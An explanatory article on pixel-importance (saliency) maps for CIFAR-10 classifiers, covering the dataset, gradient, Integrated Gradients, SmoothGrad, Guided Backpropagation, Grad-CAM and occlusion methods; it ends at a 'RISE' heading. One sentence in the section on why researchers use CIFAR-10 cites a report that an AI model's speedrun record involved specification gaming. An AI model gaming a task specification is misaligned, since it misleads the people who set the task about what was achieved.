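# Pixel-importance maps on CIFAR-10: what they show about each class and where they fail

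## CIFAR-10 and what a pixel-importance map is

A pixel-importance map, better known as a saliency map, scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. Many procedures, called attribution methods, produce such maps, and two of them can mark different regions for the same picture and classifier. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is convenient for studying these methods because experiments that would be slow on larger images take seconds.

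### The photographs

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 by labelling part of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. According to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour photographs, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000, which include 1,000 per class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

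Every CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers per image. The objects vary in size, position, pose and lighting, and other things in the scene often partly hide them.

Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, had sixty students classify the test set, with six students per image and no time limit. Their mean accuracy was 93.91%. All six students were right about 7,929 of the 10,000 images, and all six were wrong about 29. The hardest images were mostly ones where two classes look alike, such as cat and dog or deer and horse, and blur had little effect. The best network in the study was more accurate than the students, at 96.96%, but it misclassified about 108 of the 7,929 images that all six students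 got right.

Current models have little room left to improve on CIFAR-10. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy for a large general-purpose image model from Meta, and between 98.6% and 99.5% for competing models. The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a final linear layer on the CIFAR-10 training photographs. Some models don't need even this training. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), SigLIP2, which learned to match pictures with text, classified the photographs using only a sentence naming each class. It scored 93.91%, which coincidentally matches the students' figure to two decimal places.

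The predictions of a model with 99.6% accuracy differ from about 40 test labels, and some of the labels are doubtful. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 275 CIFAR-10 test images as possibly mislabeled and showed each one to five people. For 54 images, fewer than three of the five agreed with the official label. A majority chose a different class for 18 of those, and for most of the rest no answer had a majority. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point at the top of the table therefore mean very little.

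Some studies of pixel-importance maps use much weaker networks than these. One CIFAR-10 classifier in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) had four convolutional layers and a test accuracy of 74.6%. Such a network may rely on different features than a model with 99.6% accuracy, so reports of map results should always name the network used.

### Why researchers still use it

Researchers use CIFAR-10 mainly because networks train on it quickly. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) trained a network to 94% accuracy, roughly human level, in 3.29 seconds, and to 96% in 46.3 seconds. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 has since lowered the record to 1.828 seconds, in an experiment that Fulcrum describes in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. At Jordan's speed, training a thousand networks takes less than an hour. Jordan cites one project that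 trained 3 million CIFAR-10 networks to learn how predictions depend on the training examples, and another that trained 180,000 to measure how much results vary between training runs. *Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures* (2026) gives the same reason for using CIFAR-10: large sweeps that are practical on it would take too much computation on ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs.

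Several tests of pixel-importance maps need many networks, for instance one retrained from scratch for every fraction of pixels deleted, so it helps that CIFAR-10 networks take little compute to train. The small images also reduce the number of classifier runs needed to make some maps. Covering each pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph in turn and rerunning the classifier takes 1,024 runs, or about ten million for the whole test set. A single photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, would need 50,176 runs.

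The small size also makes the boundary between object and background imprecise, because at 32 by 32 pixels a single pixel can cover part of a wing and part of the sky.

### From pixel values to a confidence

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so a filter gives a large result wherever its pattern occurs, for example a dark-to-light edge. Later layers apply further filters to these results and respond to more complicated patterns over larger areas. Pooling layers in between shrink the grid of results by keeping, say, only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The last layers combine the remaining values into ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. Training adjusts the weights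 over many passes through the labelled photographs so that the correct class scores higher.

The tutorial *Showcases integrated gradients on CIFAR10 dataset*, from the attribution software library Captum, uses a very small network. It has two convolutional layers, with 6 and 16 filters, followed by three layers that output 120, 84 and 10 numbers. The network has 62,006 adjustable values in total.

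Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into ten probabilities that sum to one. If $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all ten logits multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so every probability stays the same. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence.

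One of the tutorial's four test photographs shows an airplane, which the network classifies as a ship with a confidence of 0.668. The other nine classes share the remaining probability, so the airplane class gets at most 0.332, and the ship logit is at least ln(0.668/0.332) ≈ 0.70 above the airplane logit.

As the example shows, a network can be confident and wrong. Its confidence is also a poor guide to how ambiguous a picture is. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgments of the CIFAR-10 test images, about 50 per image, and compared the spread of answers with networks' probabilities. Networks with ordinary training did not reproduce the human spread. Some pictures divided people but left the network nearly certain, and others did the reverse, even when people and the network gave the same top answer.

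A prediction and its confidence don't show which part of the image the network responded to. If the output is "ship, 0.668", the network could have responded to a band of blue along the bottom of the photograph or to a long grey shape that resembles a hull. Someone who wants to fix the error would like to know which, and a pixel-importance map is an attempt to find out.

### Two things called a per-class map

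The tutorial's network has ten logits, so an attribution method can make ten different maps of the same airplane photograph. The airplane map scores each pixel by its effect on the airplane logit, and the bird map scores each pixel by its effect on the bird logit. Each is a class map, meaning a map for one image and one chosen class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) defines its maps this way, and its definition does not require the class to be the correct or predicted one.

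Suppose the lower third of the photograph is a flat blue-grey, which raises the ship logit and lowers the airplane logit. If the maps keep the sign of each score, those pixels are positive in the ship map and negative in the airplane map. Many maps show only the size of the effect, so the same pixels would be bright in both the ship and airplane maps, and a viewer could not tell evidence for a class from evidence against it.

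Readers can easily mistake which class a map belongs to. Captum's tutorial prints the prediction, "ship", above the photograph, but the code computes the maps for the correct label, airplane, so they don't explain why the network answered "ship". Even a map for ship would not fully explain the error, because the network's choice of ship rather than airplane depends on the difference between the two logits. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have not agreed on what saliency maps are for, and that the usual ways of scoring them neglect contrastive questions, such as why a network chose one class rather than another.

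People also use "the airplane map" to mean a class-averaged map, made by computing the airplane map of every airplane photograph in the test set and averaging the scores at each of the 1,024 positions. Readers may mistake it for a description of airplanes in general.

The same pixel position can show different things in different photographs. The pixel ten from the left and twelve down may fall on a tail fin in one picture and on cloud in another. Averaging a thousand importance maps blurs anything whose position varies, which includes most of the airplane, and keeps patterns that tend to recur in the same place, such as the sky along the top edge or photographers' tendency to centre the subject. Positive and negative values can also cancel. If a position counts strongly for "airplane" in half the photographs and equally strongly against it in the other half, its average is zero, the same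 as for a position that never mattered.

Averaging over images can make sense when the thing being averaged means the same in every image. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses concepts, such as stripes, that a user defines with example pictures. It computes a single number for how much a concept contributed to a class in one image, then averages that number over many images to describe the class as a whole. The concept is the same wherever the stripes appear in the frame, but a pixel position can show different things in different images. A class-averaged pixel map is therefore weak evidence, by itself, about what a network uses to recognise a class.

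### Plausible and faithful

People who look at the airplane map of an airplane photograph hope to see an airplane, so the map seems right if it highlights the fuselage and wings. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language software, distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. This is a concern for maps because people are unlikely to double-check one that looks right.

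If a network recognised airplanes almost entirely by blue sky, a faithful map of the airplane photograph would mark the sky and leave the airplane dark, and most viewers would call it a bad map. A map that traced the wings would look much better but be wrong. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes the same problem with scoring maps by how well they match the object's location. People can draw a box around the object in advance, but not around the region a network relies on, so if a classifier uses the surroundings, a map that correctly shows this will score lower.

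Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows that looking at a map is not enough to tell whether it is correct. In its example, a network trained on ImageNet classifies a photograph of a dog behind a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Two of the attribution methods mark the dog and some areas around the book, while a third marks only the book. Rejecting the third map because it misses the dog would assume that the network relied on the dog, which is what the maps were supposed to establish.

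*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, sets a stricter standard, under which a faithful map identifies every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A map can fail by leaving out pixels the network uses or by marking pixels that have little effect on the output. People can't reliably detect either error by looking at the map.

Experiments on pixel-importance maps have focused on two questions that can be answered without judging the maps by eye. The first is whether the map depends on the trained model. If a researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and the airplane map stays much the same, the map cannot be showing what the network learned about airplanes. The second is whether the network's decision depends on the highlighted pixels. If it does, removing them should change the output more than removing low-scoring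 pixels.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) applies both checks to classifiers of mammograms. One check computes maps for networks with every learned weight randomised. The other replaces between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, once starting from the highest-scoring pixels and once from the lowest, and compares how far the classifier's score falls. If a map were uninformative, the order would make no difference.

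A map can pass one check and fail the other. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes of colour, does not use the classifier, so its output is identical for a trained network and a random one. Yet erasing the edges it marks in the airplane photograph could easily lower the airplane logit, because the network may use those edges too. Conversely, a map can change completely when the weights change and still mark pixels that the network barely uses.

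## Gradient maps, worked through on a CIFAR-10 classifier

Many attribution methods start from a derivative, which measures how fast a logit changes as one pixel value changes. The derivatives of one logit with respect to all the pixel values make up the input gradient. Deep-learning software can compute them all at once because it trains networks with nearly the same calculation. Captum's tutorial network is small enough for a reader to follow this calculation layer by layer.

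### From the photograph to ten logits

Captum's code rescales each colour value from 0–255 to between −1 and 1, so black becomes −1, mid-grey 0 and white 1. The network receives three 32-by-32 grids of these values, one per colour.

Each of the six filters in the first layer covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours. A five-pixel window fits into 28 positions along a 32-pixel row, so each filter produces a 28-by-28 grid of results, called a feature map. The function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) then replaces negative results with zero. Two-by-two pooling shrinks the maps to 14 by 14. The second layer's 16 filters produce 10-by-10 maps, which pooling shrinks to 5 by 5. The last three layers turn the remaining 400 numbers into the ten logits.

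For the airplane photograph, the ship logit is highest. The tutorial prints 0.668 beside it, but that is the largest probability across all four photographs in the batch, so it may come from another photograph. The network therefore assigns this airplane a ship probability of at most 0.668, and the ship logit may exceed the airplane logit by less than 0.70.

### Back from one logit to the pixels

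The user now chooses a class, in this case airplane. The software puts a 1 at the airplane logit and a 0 at the other nine, then works backwards with the chain rule:

- At a fully connected layer, it multiplies the derivatives by the layer's weights and adds up the products.
- At a ReLU, it passes the derivative on if the ReLU's input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise.
- At a pooling layer, it gives the whole derivative to the position that held the largest value. The other three positions in the block get zero.
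- At a convolutional layer, it slides the flipped filters over the derivatives.

The result is 3,072 derivatives, one for each colour value of each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which introduced these maps for ImageNet classifiers, justifies them with a linear approximation. Near the photograph $I_0$, the score $S_c$ for class $c$ behaves roughly like

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

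In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the score responds to that pixel. The gradient $w$ plays the same role here, and one backward pass computes the whole map.

The network's layout also affects the map. The first layer has 4,704 outputs, and pooling passes a derivative to at most 1,176 of them. A corner pixel falls inside only one window of each first-layer filter, while a pixel near the centre falls inside 25. Corner pixels therefore have fewer routes to the logit in every image, and a class-averaged map would keep this pattern.

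It also matters whether the software differentiates the logit or the softmax probability. For the probability of class $c$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The gradient of the softmax probability $p_c$ also depends on the other nine classes, so a pixel can score highly for airplane simply because it lowers the ship logit. The gradient also shrinks towards zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, which makes the map faint for the most confident predictions. The 2013 paper used the unnormalised scores, and the tutorial's maps do too, because its network outputs logits.

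### Three colour values, one score

A map needs one score per pixel, but the backward pass gives three. Suppose the airplane logit has derivatives of 0.4 for a pixel's red value, 0.1 for green and −0.5 for blue. Common ways of combining them disagree about whether the pixel matters at all:

| Rule | Score | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 | The sign and the two smaller derivatives |
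| Sum | 0 | Colour effects that cancel |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 | Colour effects that cancel, and the sign |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.65 | The sign and the balance between colours |

The sum is zero because brightening all three colours equally would not change the logit. But adding 0.1 to red and subtracting 0.1 from blue would raise the logit by about 0.09. A map that sums the channels can therefore fail to show that a network relies on blueness, which is a serious flaw when testing whether the network recognises airplanes by the sky. None of the four scores shows which colour mattered, so a researcher has to keep the three channels separate to find out.

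*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes the largest absolute value of the gradient across the color channels. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) sums over the channels, and describes the 2013 method as taking the square root of the sum of squares. Gradient maps in two papers may therefore come from different calculations.

Taking absolute values also makes it harder to compare classes. The signed ship gradient minus the signed airplane gradient is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If one derivative is 0.3 and the other is −0.3, they differ by 0.6, but their absolute values are equal. Captum's function for input gradients returns absolute values by default.

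The sign of a gradient is easy to misread. A negative derivative means that brightening the pixel would lower the logit, not that the pixel counts against the class. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, even though both are evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, whereas positive gradients were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white.

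A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, and they can make the map almost entirely black unless their scores are capped before it is drawn. Smilkov and colleagues cap scores at the 99th percentile, which affects about ten of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Captum's plotting code also cuts off outliers and then rescales each map, so equally bright pixels in two maps may have different scores.

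### Gradient times input, and saturation

The input gradient describes sensitivity to a small change, but people often want to know how much a pixel contributed to the score. In a linear model, a pixel's contribution is its weight times its value. Gradient times input applies the same idea to a network:

$$a_i = x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying each gradient by its input value gives a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if that value became zero. Shrikumar and colleagues found that this multiplication substantially improved maps for a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes. Part of the improvement may come from the photograph itself, since the multiplication can copy its sharp edges into the map.

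The scores also depend on which colour the programmer encodes as zero, even when the network's predictions are identical. Suppose the airplane logit rises steadily by 2 as a pixel goes from black to white. On Captum's scale from −1 to 1, the derivative is 1, so a black pixel scores −1, a mid-grey pixel 0 and a white pixel 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the derivative is 2, and the same pixels score 0, 1 and 2.

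Both the gradient and gradient times input fail when a function flattens out, which researchers call saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is below 1 and stays at 1 from there upwards. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x$ must be responsible because it is the only input. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods therefore give $x$ no importance.

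A CIFAR-10 classifier could behave in the same way. If a large area of blue sky has already pushed an internal value onto a flat stretch, making one pixel slightly bluer changes nothing, so the gradient map leaves the sky dark even though the network relied on it.

### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The user chooses a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then blends gradually from the baseline to the photograph, computes the gradient at each blend and averages:

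$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in output.

The match follows from completeness, the property that the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness can be used to check the error. The example gives 0.9 with 20 evenly spaced steps and 0.993 with 300, using the usual convention that ReLU has a slope of zero at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%.

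For the airplane photograph, the tutorial reports a discrepancy of 0.0243 in logit units. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) suggests comparing this discrepancy with the size of the output, which the tutorial does not print.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among the image's 3,072 colour values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that one equation with so many unknowns has infinitely many solutions, and that adding axioms may still not make an explanation meaningful.

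Sundararajan and colleagues show that different attributions can satisfy completeness, using the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits all of this increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path. An alternative from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, credits half to each input. They call preferring one of these divisions somewhat subjective, but favor the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values.

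The choice of baseline visibly changes the map. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives zero to any pixel whose colour matches the baseline, so a black baseline hides black objects. The tutorial's baseline is the photograph multiplied by zero, which is mid-grey on Captum's scale. A mid-grey stretch of fuselage would score close to zero however much the network relied on it, because the method treats the baseline colour as missing information even where it is the airplane's actual colour.

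The library's own paper, *Captum*, lists black, white and their average as common baselines for images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives on an ImageNet network:

- The image furthest from the photograph in every pixel value avoids matching colours, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph.
- A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Blurring barely changes a flat blue sky, so the sky would score near zero even for a network that identified airplanes by it.
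- Random noise can match the photograph at some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem, but the user still has to choose the distribution of the noise.

The straight path can also pick up noise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) changes the least important pixels first instead of blending all pixels at the same rate. In a photograph of a flower pot, its map has less noise outside the object.

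The tutorial also runs DeepLIFT, which compares each internal value of the network with the value it takes for a reference image. The method passes these differences back to the pixels in a single backward pass (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*). Because it uses differences over a large step, it can still assign importance to pixels where the function is locally flat. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule does not hold for such differences, so two networks with identical outputs for every image can get different DeepLIFT maps.

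### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggest this is because the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person. On an ImageNet network, they tracked one pixel's derivatives while changing the image imperceptibly. The derivatives changed significantly, even though the network kept classifying the image correctly.

SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

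$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got good results when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. Captum's tutorial uses 100 copies and a standard deviation of 0.2, which is 10% of its pixel range. It applies the noise to Integrated Gradients and averages the squares of the scores, which removes the sign and exaggerates the largest values.

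SmoothGrad does not fix saturation. In the example above, with an input of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a noisy input reaches the sloping part of the function only when the noise is at least five standard deviations below its mean, which happens about three times in ten million samples.

The noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. For a pure white pixel, half of the noisy copies exceed the maximum value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such out-of-range samples and measures its share at up to 12.62%.

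The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps more coherent than those from the raw gradient or Integrated Gradients. They count a map as coherent if, for example, it highlights the object and not the background, which tests whether the map is plausible. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a speckled map might really be central to the decision, in which case smoothing would make the map less accurate.

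### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation produces sharper maps by changing one step of the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to visualise an ImageNet network without pooling layers. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network (deconvnet), worked poorly on that network.

The three methods differ at each ReLU. Let $y$ be the ReLU's input during the forward pass and $R$ the derivative arriving from the layer above. The input gradient keeps $R$ if $y$ is positive. The deconvnet keeps it if $R$ is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both:

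| y | R | Input gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, part of the network was active and was lowering the airplane logit, but Guided Backpropagation discards its effect. The result is therefore no longer the derivative of anything the network computes.

A Guided Backpropagation map may have little to do with the chosen class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the method approximately reproduces the input image, whichever logit the user selects. It keeps a filter's contribution only if the filter responded positively to the image patch beneath it, so the filter partly resembles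 that patch. Adding many such filters with positive weights gives something close to the patch. With the ordinary gradient, positive and negative weights cancel and leave noise.

The proof does not cover the tutorial's network. Nie and colleagues estimate that a close match needs on the order of a thousand filters if each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and the tutorial's first layer has six larger ones. But Nie and colleagues found similar behaviour in VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the input-gradient map changed greatly from one logit to another, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. A crisp outline of an airplane in a Guided Backpropagation map could therefore be mostly a copy of the photograph.

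### Grad-CAM on a 32-by-32 image

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, whose feature maps respond to more complicated patterns than single pixels. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it, the method gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, equal to the average derivative of the class score over the map's $Z$ positions. It then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values:

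$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to wing-like shapes and another to waves. For the airplane class, the first would probably get a positive weight and the second a negative one, so the Grad-CAM map would be bright where the network detected wings. In Selvaraju and colleagues' example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" marked only the cat and the one for "dog" marked only the dog, but the Guided Backpropagation maps for the two classes were nearly identical. Grad-CAM cannot show evidence against a class because of its final ReLU.

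The map has only as many cells as the feature maps have positions, and software enlarges it to fit the photograph. The standard CIFAR-10 networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), called ResNets, shrink the image from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 and then 8 by 8. Their Grad-CAM maps have 64 cells. A 14-layer version in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) also halves the grid twice. Other networks differ:

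| Network | Last feature map | Width of one cell in image pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet (224 by 224) | 14 by 14 | 16 |
| Captum's tutorial network, before pooling | 10 by 10 | 3.2 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8 by 8 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 network of Springenberg and colleagues | 6 by 6 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet described by Ho-Phuoc | 4 by 4 | 8 |

A map cell on CIFAR-10 covers fewer pixels than one on ImageNet but a larger share of the picture. In an 8-by-8 map, one cell can contain a whole tail fin and some of the sky behind it, so the map cannot separate them. The smooth blobs in published figures come from enlarging the map, which adds no detail.

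Each cell also depends on more of the image than the square it covers in the enlarged map. In the tutorial's network, each cell of the 10-by-10 map depends on a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. The enlarged map places the corner cell over roughly the outermost three pixels, but the centre of its patch is seven pixels in. In a 20-layer ResNet, the patch grows to 81 by 81 pixels, so every cell can respond to the entire photograph. A cell over the fuselage may be bright partly because of the sky around it.

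One advantage of ResNets is that the logit is exactly a sum of contributions from the 64 cells plus a constant, because they average each final feature map and feed the averages into a single linear layer. Before its final ReLU, Grad-CAM shows these contributions up to a constant factor. In networks with several layers after the last feature map, such as VGG-16 and the tutorial's, Grad-CAM's weights are only a linear approximation. Bau (2024) notes in *Salience Maps* that averaging the gradients has no simple theoretical justification and is used because it works well in practice.

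Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail, and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM. Because the detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, the combined map has the same weakness as that method.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods remain available in current software. Captum's *API Reference* lists the input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and a tool that adds SmoothGrad-style noise to other methods. Captum also offers gradient attribution for large language models, which scores pieces of text instead of pixels. In 2024, Bau judged Integrated Gradients to be probably the most widespread gradient-based visualisation and described Grad-CAM as widely used. Bau also noted that gradient-based maps had been criticised for changing little when researchers randomised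 a network's weights.

Gradient maps are used in medical imaging. PyHealth, a software library for health-care models, includes plain gradient maps and an example that applies them to a classifier with the labels "Normal" and "COVID". Researchers are still testing saliency maps in this field, as in the 2026 mammogram study *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them. The input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad need only derivatives, so they work on these models without changes. Guided Backpropagation does not transfer well because its special rule applies to ReLUs, whereas standard vision transformers use GELU, a smoother function.

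Grad-CAM needs a grid, which the patches can supply. PyHealth's documentation uses the example of ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer that divides a 224-by-224 image into 14 by 14 patches. The library then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. When a CIFAR-10 photograph is enlarged to 224 by 224, each patch covers about 2.3 of the original pixels in each direction, a finer grid than a CIFAR-10 ResNet provides. But the transformer can mix information from all the other patches into each one, so the evidence behind a bright patch may have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

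## Occlusion and other maps made by changing pixels

Gradient methods use a network's internal derivatives to estimate how a logit would respond to a change. A more direct approach is to change some pixels, run the classifier again and record the difference in its output. Most methods of this kind need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. But a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, and the replacement can affect the output too.

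### Sliding a square across the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an ImageNet network recognised objects or just their surroundings. They slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest late feature map responded to text on the car, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel.

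On a CIFAR-10 photograph, an 8-by-8 square that moves 4 pixels at a time fits into (32 − 8)/4 + 1 = 7 positions along each side, or 49 in total. Suppose the airplane logit is 5.0 for the whole photograph and 3.8 with the tail covered. The score for that position is then 1.2. One way to turn position scores into pixel scores is to average them over the set $P_i$ of squares that cover pixel $i$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i}\left[z_c(x) - z_c(x^{(p)})\right]$$

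Here $x^{(p)}$ is the photograph with the square at position $p$. A negative score means covering the pixel raised the logit. Each run outputs all ten logits, so the same 49 runs, plus one for the uncovered photograph, give the maps for all ten classes.

As with gradients, using probabilities instead of logits can hide large effects. Suppose airplane and one other class are the only classes with non-negligible probability. If covering a region shrinks the airplane logit's margin over the other from 10 to 6, the airplane probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975.

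The size of the square and the distance it moves, called the stride, determine the cost and the detail:

| Square | Stride | Runs | Share of image covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 2 by 2 | 1 | 961 | 0.4% |
| 4 by 4 | 2 | 225 | 1.6% |
| 8 by 8 | 4 | 49 | 6.3% |
| 8 by 8 | 8 | 16 | 6.3% |

With a stride of 4, all pixels in a 4-by-4 block lie under the same squares, so the map has at most 64 different scores. A smaller stride gives a smoother map, but an 8-by-8 square still covers both a tail fin and the sky behind it. Covering a single pixel avoids this problem but may barely change the output, because neighbouring pixels usually show much the same thing.

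NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, a tutorial for a robustness-testing library, applies occlusion to a vision transformer on two CIFAR-10 test photographs, one of a ship and one of a cat. It moves a 2-by-2 grey square across each photograph one pixel at a time. The tutorial then simulates camera shake and makes the maps again. Depending on the amount of shake, the correlation with the original map falls to between 0.44 and 0.22 for the ship and between 0.03 and −0.12 for the cat. The tutorial describes this as a loss of map quality, but the network may have used different pixels in the shaken photographs.

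The square's fill value (its colour) matters as much as its size. As with the baseline in Integrated Gradients, a mid-grey square removes little from a mid-grey fuselage. Over blue sky, the same square removes the blue and adds a grey block with four sharp edges, and either change could be responsible if the airplane logit falls. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixel values, which avoids a uniform block but adds speckle.

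### When either of two pixels is enough

Covering one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. Take a classifier with two inputs and the output

$$f(a, b) = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b = 1$$

Suppose a network outputs max($a$, $b$), both inputs are 1, and occlusion replaces a covered input with 0. Covering $a$ leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and covering $b$ leaves max(1, 0) = 1. Both inputs therefore score zero, although covering them together lowers the output from 1 to 0. An airplane with two visible wings could cause the same problem if the network needed only one wing to recognize it.

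The opposite error occurs with min(a, b), where the output needs both inputs. Covering either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. A method has to cover combinations of inputs to tell these cases apart.

### Random masks: RISE

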